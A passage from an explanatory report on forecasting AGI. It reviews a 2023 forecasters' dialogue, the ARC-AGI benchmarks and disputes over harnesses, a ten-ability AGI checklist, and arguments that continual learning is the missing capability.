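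Kokotajlo saw the law as a form of the planning fallacy. People who imagine a project step by step forget what can go wrong, so their dates are too early. But a measured trend already includes the setbacks that occurred during that period, and nobody halves the slope of Moore's law to allow for surprises. He thought the short scenarios for AGI were mostly imagined steps and the long ones mostly extrapolated trends, so he stretched only the short ones. He could easily picture AGI in 2025, two years away, and doubled the wait to get 2027.

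The distinction is sound, and later events support it. Algorithmic progress and time horizons have both grown faster than the main forecasts assumed, so anyone who had halved those slopes as a precaution would have done worse. But a forecast of AGI also needs an estimate of what AGI requires. Kokotajlo's low estimate assumed that training on short tasks, a little training on long tasks and a few years of tinkering would be enough, which is itself an imagined series of steps. He conceded part of this in the dialogue, saying that he had wrongly assumed some company would eagerly take the fastest route to AGI, and that he now thought a lack of effort and conviction might hold progress back more than a lack of compute.

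Cotra added that almost any doubt about a four-year forecast makes it longer, because it has so little room to get shorter. Erdil asked why the same wouldn't be true of a twenty-year forecast. Cotra thought it might be, but had seen many more examples of society-wide changes that took twenty years than four.

### Six stages and three sets of odds

Kokotajlo then sketched a scenario in which superintelligent AGI arrives in the third quarter of 2026, and asked the others how each stage would change their probability of AGI by 2027. The scenario was a thought experiment and ran about a year faster than his own median forecast.

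| Stage | What has happened | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (November 2023) | Nothing yet | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 1 (early 2024) | A model better than GPT-4 can see a screen and use a mouse and keyboard | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| 2 (mid-2024) | Developers train it as a general-purpose agent, and it becomes widely popular | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| 3 (early 2025) | A bigger model plays board games and some video games decently at the first attempt | 70% | 50% | 15% |
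| 4 (mid-2025) | A model that learns continually from customers' work is a coworker to millions; AI researchers are said to be twice as productive | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| 5 (early 2026) | AI does nearly all the AI research at its developer | 95% | 87% | 95% |
| 6 (mid-2026) | Superintelligent AGI | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Over the first four stages, Kokotajlo's odds rose by a factor of 9, Cotra's by 12 and Erdil's by about 7. The three forecasters remained far apart, but they largely agreed on how much such progress should raise the odds.

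The three forecasts diverged at stage 5. Erdil's probability of AGI by 2027 went from 30% to 95%, so his odds rose from 0.43 to 19, a factor of about 44. Kokotajlo's odds rose by a factor of 2.1 and Cotra's by 2.2. If AI can reach AGI by 2027 only by passing through stage 5, the inverse of each factor is the chance of getting from stage 4 to stage 5 if AGI does not arrive by then. That chance is about 47% on Kokotajlo's numbers, 45% on Cotra's and 2% on Erdil's. Erdil was thus treating the automation of AI research as a test that almost nothing short of AGI could pass, while the other two thought AI could quite easily pass it without being AGI by 2027.

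The figures are rough guesses, and small changes near 100% greatly change the odds. Erdil's factor would have been 21 if he had said 90% instead of 95%, and Kokotajlo's would have been 3.6 if he had said 97%. Either way, Erdil would still have been the one who changed his mind at stage 5.

Kokotajlo's wording affects the comparison more than rounding does. He had described the AI as "basically doing all the work by itself". Erdil took this to mean running almost the whole company, which he could hardly imagine an AI doing without being AGI. Cotra took it to mean that AI did the machine-learning research while people managed it, and was surprised that Erdil found this so convincing. Erdil replied that on Cotra's reading he might update only slightly from stage 4, or not at all. His factor of 44 would then fall to about 1, below the others'.

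Erdil's litmus test was therefore the ability to run an AI company, which covers so many kinds of work that an AI able to do it would have little left to learn. He did not expect AI to automate research without also being able to do the rest of that work. If it did, he would not take this as a sign that AGI was near, whereas Cotra and Kokotajlo would expect AGI to follow within a few years. So METR's finding that AI had sped up research at Anthropic was weaker evidence of near-term AGI on Erdil's view than on theirs.

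### The scenario and Erdil's median world against events

Erdil had warned in 2023 that the stages were too vague to tell whether they had happened. In 2026 Kokotajlo judged that the world was roughly at stage 4, a few months late, except that models still did not learn continually. Erdil thought the world matched stage 4 in some ways and stage 3 in others. He could no longer remember what he had meant by stage 4, but he concluded that he must have pictured something more impressive, because he still did not give superintelligent AGI a 30% chance within a few years.

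The productivity claim is easier to check. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) estimates that AI was speeding up research engineering about 1.4-fold at the start of 2026 and about 1.6-fold at OpenAI and Anthropic by spring. By August, Kokotajlo put the speedup for software engineers at 2-fold, about a year later than in the scenario. Outside programming, progress has been more uneven. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) describes experiments in which AI managers ran simulated vending machines and a real café and shop, and finds that models still struggle with this kind of messy work.

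Stage 5 has not happened. Human researchers are still involved even at Anthropic, though the AI Futures Project expects AI to replace them in 2027. Erdil suggested that the scenario fits well if every interval since November 2023 is 1.7 times as long. That would put stage 4 in late 2026, stage 5 in autumn 2027 and stage 6 in mid-2028. Erdil favours this kind of proportional delay, but it doesn't refute Kokotajlo, who also expected imagined steps to take longer than planned.

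Erdil's own median scenario has done worse. In it, developers reach training runs of 10^28 to 10^30 FLOP within five to ten years and then find scaling much harder. AI wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in about five years, but AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, in less than two. The scenario also has a leading AI company that might earn $30 billion a year in 2033. OpenAI's revenue was already running at about $20 billion a year by the end of 2025, and by the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic's annual spending on compute and infrastructure was above $30 billion.

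These misses concern speed. Erdil's more distinctive prediction was that AI would be commercially valuable but still unable to do most jobs, and the café experiments fit it so far. He said in 2026 that events resembled the 75th to 80th percentile of what he had expected in 2023, which was faster than his median forecast.

### How the three revised their dates

The participants reviewed the dialogue in early 2025. Kokotajlo kept a forecast of 2027. Cotra's timelines had become much shorter, mainly because AI agents were improving almost twice as fast as expected at tasks that take a few hours. Soon after the dialogue, Cotra had begun funding benchmarks made up of such tasks and expected AI to master them within two to three years, but it was on course to do so in 1 to 1.5 years.

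Cotra had also wrongly expected an assistant that could book flights and restaurants to arrive before AI could do hour-long coding tasks. Cotra told Kokotajlo that their timelines would have come together if both the fast benchmark progress and the working assistant had happened. Kokotajlo put little weight on the missing assistant because he had never expected useful ones more than a year or two before superintelligence.

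Cotra also began to defer on timelines to engineers at METR and Redwood Research, who used the systems every day. Writing in Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI research would become almost fully automated that year. A few months later, Redwood Research put the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at just under 30%, up from about 15%.

Erdil moved from 40 years to 30, mostly because AI companies' revenue had grown faster than he expected. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025), published that April, he gave a median of about 20 years for the full automation of remote work and a 30% chance that it would take less than ten.

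That essay extrapolates from Nvidia's revenue. Erdil estimated that remote-capable workers earn about $20 trillion a year worldwide, and he took that as the revenue at which AI would have automated their work. Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, would reach it in seven or eight years if its revenue kept growing exponentially, but he expected growth to slow, as it did for internet companies after 2000. He also argued that automating an AI researcher's job is not much easier than automating remote work in general, which explains why he first read stage 5 as AGI.

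### Erdil and Barnett on how many abilities remain

In March 2025 Erdil and Barnett recorded a discussion of their own disagreement for Epoch AI. Matthew Barnett, co-author of the Direct Approach, expected AI to raise economic growth above 5% a year within 10 to 15 years, and Erdil within about 35. (Both soon left for Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate work.)

Barnett asked Erdil why he did not "update all the way". If every revision shortens a forecast, the forecaster can predict the next one and should make it now. Erdil answered that he had not revised his views often enough to show a bias. Other forecasters have revised their dates in both directions. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) found that Kokotajlo and several others moved their dates later during 2025, but that everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it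 earlier.

By 2025 Erdil gave a 20% to 25% chance that AI would match the human brain by 2030 if the compute model was basically right, and about 15% overall. His new reason for doubt was that models had trained on more computation than a brain uses while growing up, roughly 10^24 FLOP, and still lacked abilities that every adult has. A few years earlier, a believer in compute could have attributed those gaps to too little training compute. Since that explanation no longer worked, he reasoned that the models' algorithms must be much less efficient than the brain's in some respect that nobody had measured.

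Erdil thought the missing abilities were ones that people barely notice, such as carrying out a plan and changing it when something goes wrong. He drew on Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks easy for people are hard for computers. If people differ little in an ability, evolution has probably optimised it, and engineers should find it hard to match. In chess, by contrast, computers needed about 100,000 times as much computation to get from average club player to world champion, counting software improvements as extra computation. Such a wide gap between human players suggests that evolution never optimised the brain for chess.

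One of Erdil's examples was a puzzle with a row of numbered files, one of which holds a password. Under the rules, if a file is empty, so are all lower-numbered files. The password must therefore be in the last file, but the reasoning models of early 2025 paid to open files at random.

Barnett proposed estimating when AGI will arrive by counting abilities. In about ten years AI had mastered games, then language, then mathematical reasoning. If only three or four such domains remained, AGI might be 10 to 15 years away. Erdil replied that those three had taken about nine orders of magnitude of compute, and he expected only slightly more than three by 2030. At that rate, AI would master one more domain by then, and he guessed it would not be the ability to act on plans. He also distrusted the count, because each time AI masters an ability that seemed decisive, people notice others that it lacks.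 The calculation combines both ways of dating AGI. It uses compute to estimate how quickly AI masters new abilities and a list of litmus tests to estimate how many remain, so its accuracy depends on the list.

Barnett thought much of the disagreement was about how far transfer would go. He had not expected language models to generalise as well as they did, so he assumed the remaining gaps would also close. Erdil thought reasoning models mostly combined facts they had already learned. Claude had been trained on countless guides to the video game Pokémon Red and could tell a stuck player what to do, but it took about 72 hours to get out of one cave. When something unexpected happened, models often concluded the game was broken instead of questioning their plan.

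The evidence that would change his mind was much the same as in 2023. He wanted to see models become competent at Pokémon games whose walkthroughs they had not been trained on, which would persuade him more than revenue had. A rapid trend on a benchmark he trusted to measure acting and planning would also change his mind, but he knew of no such trend to extrapolate.

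## Two designed tests: ARC-AGI puzzles and a checklist of human abilities

Erdil's unfamiliar Pokémon game is one of many tests for general intelligence. AI has passed most of the older ones without becoming AGI, and researchers have since tried to design better ones. François Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles mainly test one ability, working out a new rule from very little evidence. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) lists ten abilities and tests them all.

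### Chess, conversation and pronouns

In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who had written an early chess program, suggested that a successful chess machine would have reached the core of human intellect. Douglas Hofstadter guessed in 1979 that any program that could beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent, and might sometimes prefer talking about poetry to playing chess. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 by examining about 200 million positions a second, which no person could do.

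Alan Turing proposed conversation as the test in 1950. He predicted that by about 2000 an average questioner would have at most a 70% chance of telling a computer from a person after five minutes. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had volunteers chat for five minutes with a person and a program side by side. When the researchers instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular kind of person, the volunteers picked it as the human 73% of the time. Without that instruction they picked it 36% of the time, so the result depended heavily on the instruction.

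Hector Levesque wanted a test that a program couldn't pass by bluffing. His Winograd schemas ask what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" is the trophy, but if "big" becomes "small", "it" is the suitcase. Levesque thought this required common sense about objects. The best entry in a 2016 contest scored 58%, not much better than guessing. By 2019, a language model trained on similar sentences scored about 90%, but such models still made mistakes on other tasks that no sensible adult would make.

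All these tests relied on the same assumption, that a machine could pass only by having the broad abilities a person would use.

The forecasting site Metaculus has combined several old tests in one question, which asks when somebody will announce the first "weakly general" AI. A single system has to meet four conditions:

- pass a text-only Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for chatbots;
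- score at least 90% on a difficult set of Winograd schemas;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- learn the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play.

These conditions are hard to check. The Loebner contest last ran in 2019 and never awarded the Silver Prize, so someone must decide which other experiment is close enough. Developers do not publish their training data, and any large collection of web pages probably contains more than ten SAT exams. GPT-4 reached about the 89th percentile in SAT mathematics in 2023, but outsiders could not tell whether its training data met the limit on SAT exams. It also scored 87.5% on WinoGrande, a large set of Winograd schemas, just below the required 90%. Few companies have much reason to test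 their newest model on an Atari game. People who answer the question must therefore predict what testers and moderators will do as well as what AI will be able to do, and the official date could come years after AI gains the abilities.

### Chollet's definition and puzzles

Chollet offered an explanation for such failures in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). A developer can produce skill at any fixed task by building in human knowledge or supplying unlimited practice, so high skill is weak evidence of intelligence unless we also know what went into it. Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, taking into account how unfamiliar the tasks are and how much built-in knowledge and experience the system needs. If two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at a new game, one after a hundred rounds and the other after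 a million, the first is more intelligent. *ARC-AGI*, a page by ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet set up with Mike Knoop, puts the idea as "how quickly can you learn new skills?"

Chollet published the puzzles with the definition. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, a "before" and an "after". The solver works out the rule that turns one into the other and applies it to a new "before" grid, getting every cell right. In one puzzle, the "before" grids show crooked green lines on a black background. The "after" grids are the same except that every black area completely surrounded by green has turned yellow. The solver has to notice that areas inside a loop with a gap don't change. Most people see this within seconds. The rules vary between puzzles, but all of them draw only on basic ideas about objects, numbers and shapes.

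A bigger language model trained on more text has more skills. But those skills should be of little use on a puzzle whose rule appears nowhere in the training data, so Chollet expected scale alone to fail. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that he compared skill to travelling on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones.

For several years the scores supported him. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and its much larger successors did little better: GPT-4o reached 5% in 2024. Programs that searched through combinations of hand-written grid operations beat the language models, reaching about 20% in a 2020 contest, so brute-force search could solve part of the test from the start. In June 2024 Chollet told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he doubted language models alone would solve the puzzles, though he called it an empirical question.

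### What o3's compute bought

Six months later, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on puzzles that ARC Prize does not publish, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much compute, according to a statement by Chollet that Willison (2024) reproduced. ARC Prize later estimated that the larger run cost about $4,500 a puzzle, which implies about $26 a puzzle for the smaller one.

Using 172 times the compute roughly halved the share of puzzles that o3 got wrong, from 24.3% to 12.5%. The organisers' report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) records that two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. If o3 needed another 172 times the compute for each further halving, the two halvings required to reach 97% would have raised the cost from about $4,500 a puzzle to about $130 million (4,500 × 172²). But methods improved, and a year later GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at $11.64 a puzzle, about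 1/390 of the cost of o3's larger run. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

The cheaper run matters more for the argument about scale than the expensive one that attracted attention. It scored 75.7%, up from GPT-4o's 5%, and that improvement took a new kind of training and about $26 of reasoning per puzzle. Chollet described this as "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models". He had been right that making models bigger would not be enough. But o3 was still a descendant of those models and used a great deal of compute, so the result gives little support to the view that progress would require abandoning language models.

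The old models could also solve more puzzles with search than their scores suggested. In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had GPT-4o write about 8,000 candidate programs for each puzzle, then kept those that reproduced the examples and ran them on the new grid. This solved about half of the puzzles in a public set. GPT-4o did not find its own way to adapt, because Greenblatt supplied the procedure, but its 5% score had been low partly because it got so few attempts.

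Extrapolating test scores can misdate an ability by decades. A straight line through GPT-3's 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o's 5% in 2024 rises 1.25 points a year and reaches 85% in 2088. OpenAI's o3 reached that score before the end of 2024. OpenAI had trained o3 on ARC's public training puzzles, so its score may overstate its ability to solve a type of puzzle it had never seen, but nothing in the earlier scores pointed to a jump of that size.

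### ARC-AGI-2 and the move to games

ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. Its puzzles still use grids, but their rules combine several ideas. At least two members of the public had solved each puzzle, though people solved only about three-quarters of the ones they tried. The Decoder reported that ordinary language models scored 0% and o3 scored 1% or 2%. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6% at $13.62 a puzzle.

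ARC Prize (2026) then replaced puzzles with small games in ARC-AGI-3, released on 25 March. According to Zeng, Wang and colleagues in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, a player receives a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a set of permitted actions, but no explanation of the rules or the goal. In one game, the player has to work out that it is in something like a maze, with guards and moving patrols.

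An AI scores higher if it learns from fewer actions. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. An AI scores 100% only if it completes every level of every game in no more actions than this baseline. The test resembles one that Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil discussed in 2023, in which an AI picks up a new genre of video game, though ARC Prize's games are much simpler than a first-person shooter.

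At launch the best verified score was 0.51%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78% in July, and later that month Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. OpenAI thought the official set-up was holding its model back. Between requests, the testing software kept only the notes a model chose to write and discarded the rest of its reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that when the company kept that reasoning and let the model condense long histories, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

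A harness is the software that controls a model's tools and memory. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepted general-purpose settings available to every customer but ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark. One of these is Schema, which has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and use the program to plan its moves. Zeng and colleagues, who designed Schema, reported a score of about 99% on the public games.

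GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September, came close to a perfect score without a harness of that kind. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter that uses OpenAI's own memory features. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, objects to the widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because Sol's score comes from the standard harness. With that harness, the scores are 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol, which is still a very large gain in two months.

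This time the most expensive runs did not score best. With the standard harness, Astra's most expensive run, at $49,791, had reasoning set to "none" and scored 35.2%. Its cheapest, at $26,098, used the highest setting and scored 62.7%. A model that reasons more before each move may need fewer moves. The adapter run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817. Even with reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% through the adapter, so preserving what it had already worked out made more difference than the reasoning setting.

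With the adapter and the highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep an advantage on this measure.

Much smaller systems followed within three months. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a contest entry built on an open model without internet access. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3 in nine hours on a single graphics card. It had no training on the test games and learned each one only through the prompt and through files in which it recorded confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports winning scores on the private tests of 91.25% for ARC-AGI-2, up from 24.03% a year earlier, and 72.56% for ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%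 on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapter.

| Version | Launch | Early score of leading models | First verified score above 80% | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | 0% | 87.5% (o3, December 2024) | 5 years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 0% to 2% | 84.6% (Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026) | 11 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.51% | 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra with adapter, September 2026) | 5 months |

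The shrinking intervals suggest that AI now acquires new abilities faster, but they also reflect how much effort companies put into each test. The large laboratories gave ARC-AGI-1 little attention for years. Chollet wrote in February 2026 that they had targeted ARC-AGI-2 directly, and that scores on ARC-AGI-3 would rise quickly if they targeted it too.

### Refinement or moving goalposts

On the day Astra was released, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI and was already thinking about its next test. To a critic, this looks like changing the standard just after AI had met the one ARC Prize itself had set.

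In its defence, ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. It had also promoted the test as a warning of AGI's arrival, as Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports, and Chollet had described any rapid improvement as real progress towards AGI. A warning can be useful without being proof, as long as people respond to it, as Chollet did. In February he had expected the test to last about a year, but it lasted less than six months. He said progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and brought his AGI forecast forward, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026).

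Chollet answers the charge by saying that the target was always the gap between people and AI, and that each test only samples it. When o3's results came out, he wrote that AGI will be here when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Less than three weeks later, he described the first set of puzzles as the simplest possible test of adapting to something new. A system that failed it was almost completely unable to adapt, but a pass showed only that a system had at least some ability to do so.

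Replacing a solved test is consistent with that aim, but it leaves forecasters with no result that would show AGI has arrived, even though failure on a good new test can show that it has not. The next tests may also depart from Chollet's own rule. ARC Prize is considering how to measure open-ended innovation and AI's ability to improve itself. Most people cannot do AI research, so if AI failed a test of it, the failure would not reveal the kind of gap he described.

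There are better reasons to doubt that Astra is AGI. ARC Prize notes that its games are small, follow fixed rules and have definite goals, unlike most of the world. It also believes that AGI should be able to solve them with the standard harness, with which Astra scored 62.7%. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, was impressed that Astra built symbolic models of the games but expects many failures on open-ended tasks. The score also counts only the actions taken within a game, whereas Chollet's definition counts all earlier experience. Astra trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so using fewer actions than people does not show that it learns more efficiently by that definition.

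### Ten abilities with equal weights

Hendrycks and colleagues, a group of more than thirty that includes Marcus, define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive breadth and skill of a well-educated adult. This is a lower bar than requiring an AI to do virtually all human cognitive work, because no single adult can do every job.

They take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built up from about a century of test results. The main technique is factor analysis, which looks for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. If people who remember word lists well also tend to recall stories well, but are no better than others at rotating shapes in their heads, both memory tests probably draw on a shared ability. The theory arranges many narrow abilities under a smaller number of broad ones. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad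 abilities, adapted tests for the narrow ones and gave each broad ability 10% of the total score. The revised version of their paper gives these results:

| Ability (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
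| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The zero for long-term memory storage means that neither model could keep new information from recent experience. In one test, a user asks the model to summarize the ending of a novel draft the user shared the day before. In another, the model has to format a balance sheet to a standard it discussed with the user earlier that week. Retrieval is a separate ability, which covers recalling what a model learned in training without making things up.

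The paper scores no model later than GPT-5. People have to assess its tasks by hand, so nobody can produce a new total by running a program. Results on other tests show that parts of the profile are out of date. GPT-5 scored zero on "adaptation", tested with a card-sorting game in which the player infers an unstated rule from being told "right" or "wrong". Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a much harder test of the same kind, suggest that Astra would pass easily. That would raise the total by only one percentage point, which is adaptation's full weight.

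### Why the total is a poor forecast

The total rose by 30 points in the 29 months between the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025. At that pace, the remaining 43 points would take another 42 months, and AI would reach 100% in early 2029.

Extending each ability separately gives a very different answer. Working memory rose from 2% to 4%, so at the same rate it would reach 10% in late 2032. Long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval and speed did not improve at all, so at that rate they would never reach 10%. The projection from the total gave 2029 only because fast gains in mathematics, reasoning and hearing made up for the stalled abilities, and those gains must stop when each ability reaches its maximum.

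The problem is easier to see with made-up numbers. Suppose nine abilities improve by 20 points a year, each on a scale of 0% to 100%, and the tenth does not improve:

| Year | Nine abilities | Tenth ability | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0% | 36% | 0% |
| 1 | 60% | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 0% | 72% | 0% |
| 3 | 100% | 0% | 90% | 0% |

The average rises by 18 points a year, and extending that trend gives 100% about seven months after year 3. But the average stops at 90%, because the nine improving abilities have reached their maximum. If a job needs all ten abilities, the lowest score is a better guide than the average, and it has not changed. When AI can do the job depends entirely on when somebody solves the tenth problem, and progress on the other nine is little help in predicting that date.

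The lowest score can mislead too. A deaf person might score close to zero on auditory processing and still be able to do most jobs. Lacking an ability rules out only the work that needs it, and sometimes that work can be done another way. The checklist doesn't show which of the ten abilities most work depends on, so a forecaster has to judge that.

### Objections to the weights

Equal weights produce some odd comparisons. Planning counts for 1% of the total, the same as musical judgement, which includes hearing which of two notes is higher. Erdil thinks that carrying out and revising plans may be the main thing AI lacks, yet on this scale a complete failure at planning would lower an AI's score by one point. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that they weighted the ten broad abilities equally to favour breadth. They accept that the total can mislead, giving the example of an AI that scores 90%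 but has no long-term memory storage, which they compare to a person with amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the full profile beside the total. That works well for describing a model, but a forecaster who wants one date still has to decide what the profile implies.

The choice of theory may be a bigger problem than the weights. Factor analysis finds abilities by looking at differences between people, so it is poorly suited to finding abilities that nearly everybody has to about the same degree. Erdil, following Moravec, expects those abilities to be the hardest for AI. An AI could in principle score 100% on the list and still lack an ability that psychologists never needed to measure. Hendrycks and colleagues include some skills that most adults take for granted, such as common sense, but they chose them based on what is known about people, and AI may have gaps that no human has.

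They also say that the score measures human-level cognition and does not directly predict automation. An AI that scores well below 100% might transform the economy if its strengths were the valuable ones, and one with a perfect score might still lack the specialised knowledge that many jobs need.

Another objection is that AI may not need to fill every gap in the human way. A model with no lasting memory can reread a long record of past conversations or search its notes. Hendrycks and colleagues call such substitutes "capability contortions" and argue that they hide a weakness without removing it, since rereading everything is slow, takes a lot of computation, and fails once the record grows too long. Astra's results suggest that a substitute can still help a great deal. With the same weights, better handling of its own earlier reasoning raised its best score on ARC-AGI-3 by 37 points. But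 that memory had to last only for one game, and the checklist requires memory that lasts for days.

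## Learning on the job as the missing capability

GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage on the ability checklist but 57% overall. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks no other strength can make up for that zero, because most of an employee's value comes from getting better at the job. He defines AGI as AI that could completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs, and his test for it is continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience after deployment.

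### Patel's argument and dates

Patel made his case in June 2025 in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), after spending perhaps a hundred hours building AI tools to help produce his show. He had language models tidy transcripts, pick clips to post and co-write essays, and rated their work 5 out of 10. His human editors had become extremely good with practice, but the models stayed where they were. His second essay, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), added an argument about how AI companies train their models. The two essays together give this argument:

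1. Human workers are valuable mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and improve with practice.
2. Language models do not keep what they learn on a job.
3. If human-like learning were close, companies would have no reason to train models in each skill beforehand, yet they spend billions of dollars on it.
4. AGI therefore has to wait for continual learning.

In June Patel offered two even-odds bets. One was that by 2028 AI would do his small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing people for missing invoices. The other was that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. In December he expected AGI "in the next decade or two". He thought some company would release a partial version of continual learning in 2026, and that reaching the human level might take another 5 to 10 years, until roughly 2031 to 2036.

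None of these dates follows from the argument. Patel chose 2028 because language models took four years to get from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and 2032 because GPT-1 had come out only seven years before he wrote. He also relied on compute, expecting its rapid growth to end around 2030, after which AGI would become less likely in any given year.

Patel does not treat continual learning as sufficient for AGI. He predicted that by 2030 companies would have made significant progress on it and would be earning hundreds of billions of dollars, but that he would then be naming other abilities AI still lacked. Passing a test of continual learning would therefore show that AI had overcome one known obstacle to AGI, but not that no others remained.

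### What a model can keep

METR's contractors, who are new to each project, work more slowly, which supports the premise about human workers. But Greenblatt, in a reply to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, doubted that missing context was the main limit on AI in most work. In mid-2025, AI agents did worse at software engineering than a person given three hours, which is too little time to learn much on the job. Greenblatt thought the agents were usually just confused, or bad at acting over many steps.

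Models do learn within a session. When Patel co-wrote essays with one, its suggestions were bad for about four paragraphs and improved after he had rewritten a few. This is in-context learning, and the improvement disappears when the session ends. Forecasters disagreed in 2023 about how important in-context learning was.

A longer context only postpones the loss. Written notes can carry information into the next session if they contain the right things. Patel saw Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, undo an improvement they had worked out together, because its summary of the session left out the reason for it. Better notes would have prevented that, but his more basic objection is that nobody could learn the saxophone from other students' written notes. If each beginner played once, wrote down what went wrong and handed the page to the next, none would ever play well at the first attempt.

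The analogy fits skills that consist of many small adjustments better than it fits office work. The beginner cannot play at all, whereas a model can already edit text and mainly needs to know what a particular client likes, much of which can be written in a file. The newsletter Interconnects therefore calls Patel's complaint "a systems problem rather than a learning problem", which better management of context should largely solve. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Mowshowitz adds that once he has worked out how to make AI do a task, the method keeps working. This is an advantage over training a new employee, but a person still has to work out how to make the AI do each task.

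Developers can also put new experience into a model's weights by training it again. One risk is forgetting, in which training on new data damages the model's earlier abilities. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studied this with data from Bosch, where models for predicting maintenance needs had to handle 25 product configurations introduced over five years. Methods designed to limit forgetting reduced cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with alternatives such as ordinary retraining. Continual learning therefore already works for a narrow prediction task with plenty of sensor data.

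An employee has to learn from much less. Greenblatt thinks people learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. AI could do the same through reinforcement learning, but it is worse at judging its own work and learns less from each example. He considers these differences of degree and expects both to shrink. But their size matters, because no manager would put up with having to demonstrate a task hundreds of times. One reader of Astral Codex Ten worked out that an AI that learned 100 times more slowly than a person would need 500 to 1,000 demonstrations of a task that a person picks up in 5 to 10.

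A reply to *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* suggests that many copies of a model could make up for slow learning by pooling their experience. If AI needs 1,000 times as much experience as a person but 10,000 copies gather it at once, the group learns ten times faster than the person. This should work well for accountancy, which thousands of firms do in similar ways, but not for learning one podcaster's taste, because there is only one podcaster to learn from. The reply also says that AI could not learn to win wars this way because it cannot fight a thousand of them.

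Separate weights for each customer are also expensive. Companies run large models efficiently by answering thousands of requests at once with the same weights. Patel estimates that serving one user from a private copy might take over 100 times as much compute per answer. Small add-ons to shared weights would avoid most of this extra compute, if they can hold enough of what the model has learned.

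### Training each skill beforehand

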